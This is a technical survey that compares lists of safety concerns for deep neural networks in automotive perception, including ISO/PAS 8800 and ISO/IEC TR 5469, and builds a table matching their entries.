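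*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), by engineers at the Japanese supplier DENSO, proposes treating test data as the requirements specification and training data as part of the design specification. Developers would first describe the conditions on the road and then collect test data to match, instead of dividing up a single dataset. In the paper's example, 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition has its own targets. The network must correctly classify 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night, and 80% of vehicles by day and 85% at night.

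Kuwajima and colleagues attribute the different targets to the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles in each condition. The figures are only an example, but they show that a precise data specification can still contain a poor safety decision. A lower target at night means accepting more misses for each pedestrian present, and in the mannequin trials, production cars already braked badly for people in the dark. A table of weather and time of day would also not reveal a lack of reflective clothing in the images.

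### How little of a quality standard changes

Kuwajima and colleagues reduced the problems of machine-learning models to four characteristics. The models have neither a proper requirements specification nor a design specification, engineers cannot interpret them, and they are not robust. The team then checked these characteristics against SQuaRE, a family of international standards for measuring software quality. SQuaRE builds its measures from simple quantities. For example, functional correctness is

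X = 1 − A/B,

where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. For a pedestrian detector, B is hard to determine. Detecting pedestrians could count as one function, or adults, children and people with umbrellas could each count separately. A is also uncertain, because a slight change in the image can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Kuwajima and colleagues examined 366 such quantities against the four characteristics, which gives 1,464 combinations, and found a problem in only 20. Lack of requirements specification and lack of robustness caused most of them. The study asked whether engineers could still measure each quantity, not whether its value would get worse, so the low number does not mean that machine learning barely affects quality. None of the 21 quantities under "freedom from risk" was affected, presumably because people can count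 injuries and losses however the software works. The problems were concentrated in more basic quantities, including four of the eight that measure whether the software does what it should.

### From gaps in standards to causes of wrong outputs

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann came closer to a modern concern list. The top claim in their assurance case is that the remaining risk from insufficiencies in a camera-based object detector is acceptable. They support it by going through the causes of insufficiency and turning each into a positive claim:

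- Developers have defined the environment well, and the training data reflect it.
- The detector copes with distributional shift.
- It behaves uniformly across critical classes of situations.
- It tolerates differences between the computers and software used in training and those in the car.
- It tolerates changes in the rest of the vehicle, such as another lens or a different camera height.

This form shows what a list contributes to an assurance case, since every cause becomes something the developers have to demonstrate. The sources of evidence include coverage of the training data, explanations of the network's decisions, estimates of uncertainty and black-box tests. The structure is presented as an example, not a complete safety case. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, later developed the approach into a framework with four categories of evidence.

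The claim about training and execution platforms has no separate entry in either Bosch list. An image may pass through different filters and buffers in the car than it did during training, and the network can learn to depend on such details. Abrecht and colleagues would probably classify this as domain mismatch, because they include differences in how data were processed. A software fault in a training library fits that category less well.

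Several of the early analyses also discuss the problem of updates, which the Bosch lists do not treat as a separate concern. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an old safety assessment. Kuwajima and colleagues cite the principle "change anything, change everything", meaning that a small change and retraining may change the whole model. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann therefore require an updated system to handle every situation that the previous version handled safely. An average score cannot show this, because a new pedestrian detector could miss fewer people overall and still miss a cyclist pushing a bicycle whom the old one detected.

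Salay and Czarnecki listed four things to check in the training procedure:

- differences between the training and operating environments
- distributional shift
- whether the loss function represents safety
- whether regularisation is adequate, meaning the measures that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely

The first two correspond to concerns in the 2020 Bosch list. The third appeared there only in 2024, when Abrecht and colleagues asked developers to justify loss functions that ignore severity. Salay and Czarnecki also wanted developers to establish why each test passed or failed. The KI Absicherung partners later called a similar concern "incorrect internal logic".

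Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia and Texas A&M University organised the problems around the two car standards in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They named five gaps: design specification, implementation transparency, testing and verification, performance and robustness, and run-time monitoring. Run-time monitoring is the least familiar from the Bosch lists. A monitor for ordinary software can use fixed rules to detect a crash or a departure from the ODD, but a monitor for a DNN has to predict when an ordinary-looking output is wrong, and the network's own confidence is not a reliable guide.

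Such a monitor also has to be fast. Mohseni and colleagues mention a method that estimates uncertainty by running the same image through a steering network 128 times with random parts switched off. They consider such methods too computationally demanding to be ideal on the road, and describe others that need less computation, including a second network trained to predict the first one's errors.

They sorted eight groups of techniques under three strategies that Kush Varshney had discussed in 2016. Inherently safe design removes a hazard, safety margins make the component more resilient, and safe failure keeps the car in a safe state after an error. They thought inherently safe AI was still far off, so they concentrated on the other two strategies. For the pedestrian detector, this meant training on more varied images and adding a monitor that can warn the driver. The monitor has little value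 in a car without an attentive driver.

The early lists classify adversarial attacks differently. Mohseni and colleagues class them as a security problem because somebody exploits the weakness deliberately. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann include adversarial examples under uniform behaviour, since these examples show that a network can give the wrong features too much weight. Willers and colleagues later listed attacks as part of brittleness. A reader comparing only entry titles could therefore think that some lists omit them.

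### What practitioners considered important

Most of these lists reflect the judgement of a few authors. Borg, Englund and colleagues used a wider range of evidence, from a project with Volvo and other Swedish companies. (Markus Borg later worked on the SMIRK safety case.) They searched the literature by following citations forwards and backwards from 14 starting papers, which led to a set of 64. They first tried to classify the papers with two schemes from 2016, one of them Varshney's and the other a list of five AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Neither scheme covered the material, so they made seven categories of their own:

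- state-space explosion, meaning that there are far too many possible inputs to test
- robustness to invalid inputs and difficult conditions
- systems engineering, or combining trained and conventional components
- transparency
- requirements specification
- test specification
- adversarial attacks

The categories rest on less evidence than the size of the review suggests. In the review's breakdown, the challenges come from only eight of the 64 papers, and just one paper mentions adversarial attacks. The review also shows how old some of the concerns are. It found 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mainly about neural networks for controlling aircraft, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, mainly about cars. No solution in the 64 papers addressed requirements specification or systems engineering.

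In the summer of 2017, the team also surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Robustness stood out, and 29 respondents called it extremely important. Adversarial attacks seemed least urgent, by a small margin. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution and probabilistic methods the least, whereas the academic papers had mostly proposed formal proofs, control theory and probabilistic methods.

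These preferences deserve only moderate weight. The team recruited respondents through its own network and LinkedIn, and none of them claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Their ratings of state-space explosion and transparency were also highly correlated (0.91). Borg, Englund and colleagues see this as a sign that the two issues are closely connected in large networks, but many respondents may instead have failed to distinguish between them.

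The preference for robustness is also hard to interpret, because participants in the six workshops often used the word to mean "something you can trust". They were more specific when they discussed an animal detector, which should neither miss an animal nor cause needless braking in dusk, rain or sun glare. Truck engineers also asked how far they could reuse images from a car's camera, which sits much lower than a truck's. These examples would fall under several entries in the Bosch lists, including brittleness and domain mismatch.

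### Lists that follow the development process

Later lists focus more on when a problem arises and who can correct it. In *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022) aim to list every concern at each stage of developing a visual deep-learning algorithm. Their nine concerns are an incomplete dataset, an inadequate dataset, insufficient or noisy data, an ill-matched architecture, unfitting metrics, incompatible benchmarks, black-box behaviour, defective hardware and a hostile environment.

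This list has nine concerns, as does the Bosch list of 2020, but the contents differ. It includes defective hardware, which is not specific to DNNs and which a carmaker would normally deal with under ISO 26262. It also has entries on architecture and benchmarks that the Bosch list lacks. The names of the data concerns overlap, which makes the list harder to use in practice. An engineer who finds too few pictures of wheelchair users could plausibly call the dataset incomplete, inadequate or insufficient. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu want developers to use concern lists to build a safety case for each application and to rely less on broad standards.

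*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, has the longest of these lists, with 24 "AI hazards" collected from the literature. In the paper, a "hazard" is an underlying cause that stops an AI system from performing its intended function. Such a cause comes near the beginning of the SOTIF chain, well before the car's dangerous behaviour, so a reviewer should not copy these hazards into a vehicle's hazard analysis.

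Schnitzer and colleagues classify each hazard by life-cycle stage, mode and level. The stage, from scoping to maintenance, shows when to deal with the hazard, and the mode shows what kind of method to use. The level indicates who has to act by showing whether the hazard concerns the AI software or the whole application, which includes the vehicle and its surroundings.

| Mode | AI hazards | How a team assesses them |
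|---|---|---|
| Procedural (10) | Inadequate specification of the ODD; inappropriate degree of automation; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; inappropriate transparency to end users; missing hardware requirements; untrustworthy data source; lack of data understanding; inappropriate data splitting; poor model design choices | For example, a second person reviews the written reasons for decisions |
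| Technical (11) | Incorrect labels; data poisoning; insufficient data representation; problems of synthetic data; over- and underfitting; unreliability in corner cases; lack of robustness; uncertainty concerns; operational data issues; data drift; concept drift | Metrics with acceptance thresholds |
| Socio-technical (3) | Discriminative data bias; harm to users' data privacy; lack of explainability | Metrics, with human judgement about social and cultural values |

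Eleven of the 24 hazards can arise while developers collect and prepare data. Some entries are more specific than their counterparts in the Bosch lists. Data poisoning means that an attacker inserts harmful examples into the training set, which is different from placing a misleading patch in the street. Synthetic data has its own entry, which would have been relevant to the generated street scenes in KI Absicherung.

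The list also separates data drift from concept drift. Data drift corresponds to distributional shift over time in the Bosch lists. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. It would occur if the pedestrian detector's developers decided that people on scooters should now count as pedestrians. Some of the old labels would then be wrong, even if the images stayed the same.

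To show why the life-cycle stages are useful, Schnitzer and colleagues point to evidence that standard detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The cause might be the training data, the loss function or the performance metric. These result from different decisions made at different times, so a team could not work out where to start from a single entry for "bias".

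The modes are less convincing in places. For example, inappropriate data splitting is classed as procedural, a category described as hard to quantify. For the pedestrian detector, a simple program could find neighbouring video frames split between the training and test sets by comparing recording times and places. A team that relied only on a written justification could miss this easily measured error.

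At each stage of development, the team selects the hazards that could occur, discards those that do not matter for the application and records its reasons. It then sets a metric and a limit for each remaining hazard, reduces any that exceed the limit and assesses them again. The team also has to check whether fixing one hazard has worsened another.

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrated the process on a network that detects dangerous faults in power grids. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions and worked through four of the hazards. They ruled out discriminative bias because the data consisted only of voltages and currents, and they judged deliberate attacks extremely unlikely. Neither decision would carry over to a camera pointed at people on a public street. The interviews simulated the decisions a team would make, so they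 show that people can follow the process but not that it made the network safer.

### Why the lists differ so much in length

The works count different things, which explains much of the difference between a list of four problems and a list of 24.

| Work | Unit | Entries | Scope | Main intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salay and colleagues, 2017 | Area of ISO 26262 affected by machine learning | 5 | Hazard analysis and software development | People revising the standard |
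| Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017 | Cause of insufficiency, stated as a claim | 5 | Camera-based object detection | Writers of assurance cases |
| Salay and Czarnecki, 2018 | Process requirement | 12 new, 3 amended | Supervised learning in car software | Developers and people revising the standard |
| Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019 | Category of challenge | 7 | Verification of safety-critical machine learning | Researchers and industry |
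| Kuwajima and colleagues, 2019 | Characteristic of a model | 4 | Safety-critical machine learning, with driving as the example | Researchers and quality engineers |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2019 | Gap in meeting the standards | 5 | Machine learning in autonomous vehicles | Machine-learning and safety engineers |
| Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, 2022 | Safety concern | 9 | Visual deep learning | Writers of safety cases |
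| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | AI hazard | 24 | AI in any industry, mainly DNNs | Developers, domain experts and auditors |

The longest list includes some entries because its scope is broad. One is privacy, which matters when a carmaker records people in the street, although a privacy breach does not make the car miss a pedestrian. Other entries come from dividing a problem more finely. Schnitzer and colleagues list separate hazards for labels, data splitting and synthetic data, while Kuwajima and colleagues would treat much of this as part of designing the training data.

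Lists with more specific entries can be much longer. Kuwajima and colleagues describe CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 individual risks for computer vision, which they suggest using to judge how much a test set covers. Broad entries such as "lack of robustness" can't be used this way because they don't specify which images to collect. However, conditions also occur together, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

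## Adding the error causes named in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

Small teams of researchers and engineers wrote most of the lists so far, but international committees wrote ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. These two documents therefore reflect wider agreement, and an assessor is more likely to expect developers to know them. Both cover causes of error in separate clauses on data, testing, hardware and operation, so a reviewer has to collect the causes to make a concern list in the Bosch style.

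ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is classed as a "publicly available specification" but costs 227 Swiss francs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report for all industries and is also for sale. The free previews include the tables of contents and introductions, but not the root cause classes or the annex on safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800. The longest preview of TR 5469 ends partway through the technology classes. Papers by engineers who have applied the documents fill some of these gaps.

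### Three kinds of error

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO limits it to dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from three kinds of error in the AI. In the pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

- **Output insufficiency:** The network misses a woman in a reflective jacket, although every part works as built.
- **Systematic error:** A programming mistake swaps the red and blue channels whenever the car loads an image.
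- **Random hardware error:** A memory fault flips one bit in the network's weights.

ISO 21448 covers output insufficiencies, and ISO 26262 covers systematic and random hardware errors. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. The Bosch lists deal almost entirely with output insufficiencies, so a team that adopts the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 needs a second source for the other two kinds of error.

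ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to such a controller, but ISO 21448 does not. ISO/PAS 8800 is less specific than the Bosch lists, because it concentrates on machine learning in general and does not go into the details of DNNs. It also leaves hazard analysis to existing standards, so its users start with safety requirements already derived for the whole vehicle.

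ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building an assurance case for each project. It does not set a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. According to ISO, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk.

### Which parts of the car it covers

A car with a DNN still consists mostly of ordinary parts, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 separates the AI parts from the rest. An "AI system" contains one or more "AI components". A component can be an AI model, such as a trained DNN, or a step that prepares the model's input or processes its output. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models in it. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function, everything outside the AI system, and any AI component that is not a model.

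In the running example, the DNN falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the brake controller and the code that resizes each camera image fall under ISO 26262. This division is not entirely clean, because the DNN may depend on the image filter in the resizing code. If a programmer replaces that filter with a better one, the new code can pass every test under ISO 26262 and still cause the DNN to miss people.

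A low safety rating does not exempt a component either. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module checks whether the car is on a motorway, but it might mistake a road running alongside for the motorway and offer the feature there.

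Abbaspour and colleagues first analysed this error under ISO 26262, which combines severity, exposure and controllability (the driver's ability to control the situation). The error scored 2 on each scale, which is too low for any ASIL. They then analysed it under ISO 21448 and found the same severity and controllability. Under that standard, however, any values above zero require a closer look at the remaining risk, which developers relying on the ASIL alone would have missed.

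### A causal model in four pages

The causal model in Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 consists of a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root cause classes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. According to ISO, the model helps developers understand the sources of functional insufficiencies and then derive safety requirements and ways of reducing risk. Abrecht and colleagues define safety concerns as such sources, so a published list of concerns could supply candidates for the start of ISO's chain.

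The root cause classes take up only about one of the clause's roughly four pages, so they are probably a few broad categories rather than a long list like the 24 AI hazards of Schnitzer and colleagues.

Skoglund and colleagues describe three places where engineers look for the cause of an AI error, although these may not match ISO's classes exactly. If the detector misses the woman in the reflective jacket, the three possibilities are:

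- **The safety requirements:** Nobody specified that the detector must cope with reflective clothing at night.
- **The dataset:** The requirement exists, but the training images contain too few such people.
- **The model design:** The images are there, but the network shrinks each picture so much that a distant figure disappears in the glare.

Different people would have to work on each possibility, and new images would not help with the third. Some causes, such as a mistake in the training procedure, do not fit neatly under any of the three places, though Skoglund and colleagues include changes to the development process among the possible remedies.

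Their own case was an AI model that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. They started with the ways ordinary sensors fail, taken from ISO 26262. A sensor's signal can leave its valid range, be off by a constant amount, get stuck or oscillate. A simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature would handle some of these failures. The team derived three "AI concerns" from the safety measures that remained for the AI part. One is whether the system detects during driving that the estimate is stuck or oscillating.

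Unlike most concerns in the Bosch lists, these describe what a wrong output looks like rather than where it came from. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be a box that flickers or sits half a metre too far to the left. Skoglund and colleagues separately name two underlying causes that are already in the Bosch lists: unsuitable training data, and data that no longer match the conditions of use.

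The battery example also shows why it helps to classify errors by their effect. Skoglund and colleagues were most worried about underestimates of the charge, which they associate with the worst hazard, a battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment. A car that underestimates the charge may keep charging a full battery. An overestimate of the same size might only leave the driver stranded.

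### Looking for causes in the data

ISO/PAS 8800 covers causes in more detail in its clause on data. The part on dataset safety analysis (11.4.3) is about six pages long, longer than the whole causal model. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the aim of this analysis as finding insufficiencies in a dataset that could affect safety and proposing countermeasures. Developers repeat the analysis at several stages of the dataset's life, from requirements through design, collection and checking to maintenance.

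The document also emphasises a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirement. Suppose the detector must recognise people in reflective clothing at night, and the team has decided that this takes 5,000 images. If somebody later deletes 2,000 of them because of a privacy complaint, the link shows which safety requirement has lost support. The team can also use the link to find which data to add if it extends the safety requirement to heavy rain. The Bosch lists name missing data as a problem but do not include this kind of link.

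Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of the AI system as a whole. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, its objectives are to detect faults and AI errors that could violate the safety requirements, find their causes, and develop measures against them. Skoglund and colleagues describe one way to do this analysis, starting from a failed test. Engineers estimate how much the failure matters for safety, look for the root cause, and then define ways to prevent, detect or control it.

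Engineers can also look for causes before any test has failed, using established techniques such as fault tree analysis, although these reveal little about the inside of the network. When Abbaspour and colleagues drew a tree of causes for the motorway error, they considered a "latent learning problem", which is too vague to act on. An engineer can use a concern list to replace that entry with specific causes, such as wrong labels on roads beside motorways or too few images of those roads.

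### Properties that a safe AI system should have

Besides error causes, ISO/PAS 8800 covers properties that an AI system needs in order to be safe. Annex D discusses them in about two pages. ISO describes them as a subset of the properties in ISO/IEC 22989, the general standard on AI terminology.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how a team might use such properties to write requirements. They applied three of them to the module that recognises motorways:

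| Property | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the image is blurred or noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Freedom from bias | Accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |

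They offer these requirements as a proof of concept, and the reliability requirement would need more work. Under another requirement, the module must update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, there are at least 180,000 in ten hours, and an accuracy of 99% permits 1,800 errors or more, while the second half of the reliability requirement permits only one. The two halves may refer to different things, but a tester would have to know what to count for each.

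The example also shows a limit of working from properties. A team can find that the pedestrian detector is not robust to rain without knowing why, so the team still needs a list of causes to decide what to change.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds to the earlier lists

The gap analysis of ISO 26262 takes up about seven pages in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800. The headings in the final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), show that the annex adapts two parts of ISO 26262, on system development and on software. A separate annex explains how to identify software units inside a system based on neural networks. The 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues treated a whole trained component as one unit.

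Two other clauses cover problems that have no separate entry in the Bosch lists. One covers confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build a model, which would include a fault in a training library. The other is the ISO/PAS 8800 clause on operation, which addresses change after release and covers field data, retraining and renewed approval. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must have a modified AI system approved again before it goes back on the road.

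Annex G lists architectural and development measures. Some of its headings in the draft resemble entries in the 2024 Bosch list, including distributional shift, uncertainty and "alignment of intention".

### How TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

TR 5469 instead starts with how adequate existing safety standards are for a particular use of AI. It builds on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not address AI, and that some forbid it.

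The report gives an example classification scheme with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes what the AI does. The definitions below paraphrase ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), and the examples are invented for the running case.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make automated decisions about its function | The DNN whose boxes trigger the brakes |
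| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A network that checks whether the camera is working |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A network that labels the detector's training images |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A program that helps engineers design a warning light |
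| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids busy crosswalks, so the car makes fewer emergency stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A voice assistant on its own computer |

The technology class describes how well existing standards fit the AI. As *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the scheme, engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing techniques, but can do so only partly for Class II and not at all for Class III. The class depends on the problem as well as the technology, because ISO also relates it to the problem's complexity.

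TR 5469 also describes a "three-stage realization principle" for AI that cannot comply directly with the existing standards. For each stage, developers select the properties relevant to their application and derive acceptance criteria from them. The headings of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), include an automotive example and a robotics example.

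### Classifying the pedestrian detector

The usage level of the pedestrian detector is A1 because the DNN is part of the system that prevents collisions, and its output determines whether the car brakes, without human confirmation. An attentive driver would make a missed pedestrian less dangerous but would not change the level, since the braking decision would still be automatic.

The technology class is less certain. Class I seems unattainable without a full specification. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods remain usable, which suggests Class II. An assessor could still argue for Class III if the developers had no convincing substitute for the other half. Class II might be easier to justify for SMIRK, which has a much simpler ODD, than for a city detector with the same type of network.

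The German railway project safe.trAIn faced the same decision. It ran from 2022 to 2025 and developed ways to show that a driverless regional train can safely detect people and large obstacles on the track. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the project partners examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. For most of these, the partners found too little practical experience to recommend how to apply them at a given safety level. They then used a draft of TR 5469 to classify the train's perception system.

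Meller and colleagues understood the draft to mean that AI becomes very hard to use in a safety function when its learned parameters are too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. They concluded that developers should give the network less to do by dividing the problem into smaller parts, testing each separately, and using conventional methods wherever possible. In the running example, ordinary code could calculate whether a person is in the car's path, so the DNN would only have to find the person. The DNN's usage level would still be A1, but the developers would have a better case for Class II.

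The usage levels can also be hard to apply. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate conventional system shuts the plant down in an emergency, so the paper assigns the AI to level D. But operators who trust a wrong prediction may react too late, so that the emergency system has to act more often. ISO/IEC gives a change in how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. The choice between levels C and D matters because the paper treats level D as permission to keep updating the model while it is in use.

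### The risk factors in TR 5469

Clause 8 of TR 5469 comes closest to a list of concerns. It discusses properties of AI systems and their related risk factors, which ISO/IEC considers highly relevant to the classification. The table gives the main headings and what each might mean for the pedestrian detector.

| Heading | Possible meaning for the detector |
|---|---|
| Level of automation and control | Nobody is watching the road when the network misses someone |
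| Transparency and explainability | Engineers cannot tell why it missed a cyclist pushing a bicycle |
| Complex environments and vague specifications | The requirements do not mention people in costumes |
| Environmental changes | Electric scooters become common after training |
| Learning from the environment | The car keeps training on its own recordings and gets worse at rare cases |
| Adversarial and malicious inputs | Somebody puts a misleading pattern on a wall |
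| AI hardware | A fault in the processor changes the result of a calculation |
| Maturity of the technology | The team uses a new type of network that few people have tested |

Several of these match entries in the 2024 Bosch list, but level of automation, hardware and maturity do not. Those three describe, respectively, how the network is used, the computer that runs it, and the state of engineering knowledge. None of them would explain why a detector on working hardware missed a particular pedestrian, but they affect how much evidence an assessor should want.

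The Bosch list also has no separate entry for learning from the environment, presumably because manufacturers normally stop training the network before release. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two problems with such learning. Continued learning can give common cases more and more weight, so the model moves away from rare but real ones. It also undermines earlier tests, since the system on the road is no longer the one that passed them. Both problems also arise, more slowly, when a manufacturer regularly retrains the detector on data from its customers' cars.

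Under verification, TR 5469 has headings for five other causes: no specification exists in advance, engineers cannot separate particular behaviours, tests cover only part of the possible inputs, the system is hard to predict, and conditions drift over time. The second is the least familiar, and probably means that nobody can isolate the part of a network that recognises children, for example, and test or repair it alone.

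### How the documents fit together

ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the general framework of TR 5469 to road vehicles, including its guidance on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, development frameworks and redundant architectures. ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly refer to the report's usage levels or technology classes, so a team can follow it without deciding whether its detector belongs to Class II or Class III.

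The introduction matches Class I with technology for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. It matches usage levels A1, A2 and C with AI that performs a function or serves as a safety mechanism, where ISO/PAS 8800 itself is relevant. It omits level D because an isolated voice assistant has no safety requirements. It also omits levels B1 and B2, and ISO confirms that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. The network that labels the detector's training images is one of these tools. Its mistakes can end up in the detector, so a reviewer should cover them under labelling quality.

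*AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the titles of two related annexes: Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, "Implications for Machine Learning", and Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, which covers safety and cybersecurity for AI in automated driving systems. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises the concepts in both annexes and adds guidance on requirements, safety analysis and evidence. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, so the two were probably developed in parallel. For the pedestrian detector, Annex B is more specific than ISO/PAS 8800.

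Other ISO/IEC documents cover individual concerns in more detail. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists separate documents on bias, the robustness of neural networks, data quality and synthetic data. ISO refers readers of ISO/PAS 8800 to the ones on bias and robustness.

### Successors under development

Both documents will have successors. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and a series of full international standards is to follow. The first two parts entered the committee's work programme on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. The committee has also been preparing a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases since June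 2026.

The scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors", whereas ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The new wording may just be shorter, or it may mean that the root cause classes will change. Anyone who builds a concern list on these classes should therefore record which edition they used.

The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that sets requirements rather than only giving descriptions. It began as a single document, but in May 2024 ISO/IEC closed that project and, on the same day, registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain the requirements. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, on examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will include details specific to machine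 learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety. The security advice could help with adversarial patches, which ISO 21448 excludes.

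## Lining up the lists and finding where they diverge

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that several taxonomies of DNN limitations exist but the field has not agreed on one. They adopted the five categories of Sämann and colleagues because they found the properties in ISO/PAS 8800 too broad for perception and those in TR 5469 too far from how DNNs behave. Adopting one list is quick, but an assessor may be working from another. A comparison table shows a team which entries correspond and which topics its own list leaves out.

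### Building the table

The table takes one list as its rows and puts the nearest entry of each other list beside them. The fourteen concerns of Abrecht and colleagues make good rows because they deal with driving perception and each has a written definition. Each match gets one of four marks, which describe the other list's entry relative to the row:

- **Same:** it covers about the same problems.
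- **Broader:** it covers the row's problems and others as well.
- **Narrower:** it covers only part of the row.
- **Absent:** the list has no entry for the problem, although the text may mention it.

Pavlitska and colleagues use ticks to show which of eight standards and the EU AI Act cover each of the five limitations they list. Ticks are faster to fill in, but a document that covers only attacks gets the same robustness tick as one that covers all of robustness.

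Some entries are broader than the row in one way and narrower in another. Marking these as narrower is safer because it reminds the reviewer to look for the missing part.

Reviewers should compare definitions, because titles can mislead. The table marks "Inadequate specification of the ODD", from Schnitzer and colleagues, as narrower than the similar-sounding concern from Abrecht and colleagues that the ODD is hard to specify. A team can correct an inadequate specification by writing a better one, but the limits that Abrecht and colleagues describe remain even when the specification is as good as people can make it.

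Entries that match no row go on a separate list, so that topics Abrecht and colleagues left out stay in the comparison. Nine of the 24 AI hazards are on that list, including data poisoning, privacy and degree of automation.

Teams should match entries across the lists before removing irrelevant ones. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) filters its list for each use case, so that "problems with synthetic data" applies only to projects that use such data. If a project starts using synthetic images later, a record of the match will help.

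### The comparison table

The columns for the two standards documents are based on clause headings, including some from the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, and on properties reported by Pavlitska and colleagues and in *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026). The marks in these two columns are the least certain, because a heading shows that a document covers a topic but not how much of the topic it covers.

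| Row: concern in Abrecht and colleagues | Willers and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Broader: SC-1 | Absent | Narrower: inadequate specification of ODD | Same: input space definition | Broader: complex environments and vague specifications |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Broader: SC-1 | Broader: generalisation | Same: insufficient data representation | Same: completeness and representativeness of data | Narrower: limited test coverage |
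| Distributional shift over time | Same: SC-2 | Broader: generalisation | Same: data drift | Broader: distributional shift | Same: environmental changes |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Same: SC-7 | Absent | Same: inappropriate data splitting | Broader: dataset safety analysis | Broader: data preparation |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Same: SC-8 | Absent | Same: incorrect data labels | Broader: dataset safety analysis | Broader: data preparation |
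| Susceptibility to data biases | Broader: SC-1 | Absent | Narrower: discriminative data bias | Same: bias and fairness | Absent |
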